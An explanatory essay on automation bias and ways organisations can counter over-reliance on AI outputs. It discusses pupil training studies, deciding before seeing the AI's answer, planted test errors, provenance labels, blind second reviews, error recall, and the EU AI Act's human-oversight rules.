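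Pupils who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, but this difference was not significant. With so few pupils, the result is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a range from 27 percentage points fewer wrong answers accepted to 13 points more. Pupils who read the longer text also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, and this difference was significant.

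If those averages held for a tool that is wrong one time in ten, the text would make people reject about 16 more right answers and fewer than one more wrong answer for every 100 answers they saw. People who reject a wrong answer may also fail to find the right one. Pupils in the two groups rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but found the correct answer only 22 times.

Puppart and Aru left out five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the text. This makes sense when testing what the text can teach, but if an employer emails a guide to 500 people, many will spend as little time on it. Other short texts have done better, reducing over-reliance in experiments by Chiang and Yin (2021) and by Morrill and Noetel (2023), which the same paper cites.

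Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised predicting whether a chatbot would answer a question well, judging its answer and asking again. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, and half of the questions suggested to them lacked important information.

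The workshop group used 51.5% of these poor questions unchanged, compared with 66.7% in the other group. After using one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. The study didn't find them less willing to use the good questions, so they seem to have become more selective rather than just more suspicious.

However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The study also left out checking facts against outside sources, the skill that would have saved the library assistant. A longer course does not guarantee success either, since the doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had taken 20 hours of training.

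### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that designs that forced people to think, such as asking for their own decision first, reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective designs least.

Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions before seeing the AI's answers. She gets 100 wrong, the AI gets 50 wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 140 questions, and both will be wrong on only five. A third person who carefully checks those 140 can catch nearly all the errors. If the reviewer sees the AI's answers first and leans towards them, many of those disagreements will never appear.

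People who record their own answer before seeing the AI's may still defer to it. In Chanda's study of dermatologists and Rosbach's study of pathologists, some participants abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so they don't show how much deciding first helped. But both kept a record of the first answers, which made it possible to count the changes. An organisation that keeps such a record can also count them, and can ask a colleague to review each one.

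The drawback is that the person does the whole task herself. That is normal practice for a mammogram, but someone who asks for a summary of a 60-page study is trying to avoid reading it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most remedies for over-reliance concern choices between right and wrong answers, and suit writing poorly because people want to write without interruption. A manager could still apply the idea to the one figure that matters by finding the branch's visitor numbers in the study before reading the briefing paper.

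### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by adding known errors to the work they check and counting how many they approve. The safeguards above don't measure this. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose a manager plants 40 errors and the reviewer catches 28, a miss rate of 30%. If the reviewer also found 14 real errors in the same documents, and is equally good at finding both kinds, there were probably about 20 real errors and six are still there. The estimate is rough, because 12 misses in 40 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 18% to 45%. Still, planting errors is much quicker than waiting for 40 real ones, which the manager would also have to find herself.

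The planted errors must resemble the real ones. Participants in the emissions experiment caught simple slips far more often than figures that broke the reporting rules, so a manager who planted only misplaced digits would badly underestimate how many harder errors her reviewers miss.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may help reviewers stay alert. But a reviewer who suspects a test may check more carefully than usual, and a planted error could end up in a real record, as the false diagnosis in London did. The safest method is to plant errors in copies that cannot reach a patient, a court or a customer. At ten minutes each, 40 copies take less than seven hours to review.

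### Labels that travel with the claim

A label saying "written by AI" is easy to add but doesn't reliably make readers more careful. The Greek teachers corrected a harsh score less fully when it carried an AI label. The library board needed a note beside the figure, such as "AI summary of the consultants' study, no page given, nobody has checked this". That would have shown the source and the missing check, so any board member could have asked for page 41.

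A label identifying a claim as AI-generated also has to stay attached to the claim. The London summary was marked as the work of Annie AI, but a diabetes code would have reached the screening list without that mark. The analyst used AI a second time to turn a chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report. In both cases, a label at the top of the first document would have been lost at the next step.

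For a few important figures, this takes a minute or two each. The harder problem is that the label depends on the honesty of the person who used the tool. Someone who used it against the rules, like the intern in New Jersey, has a reason to leave the label off. A rule that requires disclosure and punishes every use will probably produce few labels. A source can also mislead, as it did some of the skin doctors, so the next reader still has to read the page the label points to.

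### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

A second check is independent only if the organisation gives the reviewer the original documents and the question without showing her the AI's answer or her colleague's. The fingerprint examiner who verified a match, for example, could have received prints from several people without being told which print his colleague had chosen.

Independent checking is difficult to maintain. In hospitals, the nurses Westbrook and colleagues observed rarely did it, probably because telling a colleague the answer is quicker and more natural. To keep the checks independent, the computer system has to hide the first answer until the second person has entered hers.

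A blind check takes almost as much work as doing the task again, so few organisations can check everything this way. It makes most sense before a step that is hard to undo, such as an arrest or the closure of a branch. Blind checks on a random sample of everything else would still show how often the first reviewer was wrong.

### Recalling what relied on the error

Once someone finds an error, the organisation has to find every document and decision that relied on it. Massachusetts managed this after the report from Lowell because one program had scored all the affected essays and the state knew where the results had gone.

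Text that people copy by hand leaves no such trail. Haber mentions an article that the journal *PLOS ONE* retracted after finding 18 references nobody could verify. People who look up the article will see the retraction, but those who already cited it have no reason to look again. He also describes a Springer Nature textbook on machine learning with a dozen fabricated or faulty citations, which the publisher did not formally disclose.

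Suppose three documents copy a false figure, three more copy each of those, and three more copy each of those in turn, making 39 copies. If each author passes on a correction 80% of the time, it will reach about 22 of them. If the organisation keeps a list of all 39 and writes to each author directly, with the same 80% success rate, it will reach about 31.

Besides correcting the text, somebody has to ask each recipient whether they based any decisions on the false claim. Deleting a false diagnosis from a patient's notes, for example, may not remove him from an invitation list that a computer has already made. Haber's five-stage framework of prevention, containment, control, mitigation and resilience places this work under mitigation, which means correcting decisions that false information has shaped. Recall can't fix errors that nobody finds. It takes little work if the organisation has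 kept the records, but a great deal if it hasn't.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), the provider must enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system (the "deployer") to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

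These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, is now 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for certain systems already on the market.

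Even then, the rules would miss many error cascades. A program that scores school essays would probably count as high-risk, but a consultant who pastes references into a chatbot, or a lawyer who asks one for precedents, probably isn't using a high-risk system. Haber criticises the Act for focusing on institutions and largely overlooking professionals who use consumer tools.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find problems within its scope too. The provider must make people aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, tiredness and poor training. They argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a similar duty. They also fear that providers will try to meet their own duty by just printing a notice. The third experiment with tissue samples suggests that a notice might achieve little, although its participants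 learned about the AI's errors rather than about their own tendency to follow them.

The rule is also hard to enforce. One wrong approval doesn't prove bias, since careful people make mistakes, and a court often can't say what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If it picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but an overseer could still reasonably think the process was fair. If she approves the list, it is unclear whether she was biased towards the machine or disagreed with the threshold.

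The rule on automation bias also has a loophole. A provider can classify certain systems as not high-risk, for instance if they are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider may therefore avoid the rule by pointing to a human review that automation bias could make worthless.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement by experiment would be best, but doubt that lawmakers will demand something so expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar choice between simple checklists and costly tests of whether oversight works. Planted errors could make such tests cheaper. Their right answers are already known, and testers can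 plant enough of them to tell a bad habit from a single lapse.

*Article 14* also prohibits acting on an identification by certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. It is unclear whether "separately" means that the second person must not know the first one's conclusion, so a verification like the one in the Mayfield case might satisfy the rule.

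### Can a required review make things worse?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security and help justify using faulty algorithms. He wants agencies to show, before they use a system, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

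Whether a weak review does harm depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a benefits office makes mistakes in 4% of its decisions, and a new AI system would make them in 10%. The office expects reviewers to catch nine in ten of the system's errors, which would leave 1%, so it buys the system. The reviewers catch only three in ten, which leaves 7%. Because the office relied on the review when it chose to buy, its error rate has risen from 4% to 7%. But if it would have bought the system anyway, the same review has lowered the rate from 10% to 7%.

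Green's argument is strongest when the review is the reason for adopting a system. It is weaker where people already use the tools regardless of the rules, as lawyers and police officers do. Removing the reviewer there would eliminate a check but leave the errors. The nurse in London and the teacher in Lowell also caught problems that no software had flagged, and a review gives someone the authority to act on such doubts.

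Green's demand for evidence is compatible with keeping human review. Before relying on reviewers, the benefits office could give them 100 old cases with known answers, including some of the system's real mistakes, and measure how many mistakes they catch. If they catch three in ten, the office can try having them decide before seeing the system's answer, give them more time, or decide not to buy the system. A military commander with one report about one ship can't run that test on her decision, but she can ask someone who hasn't read the report to look at the manifest and the intercepts and say what the ship is carrying.
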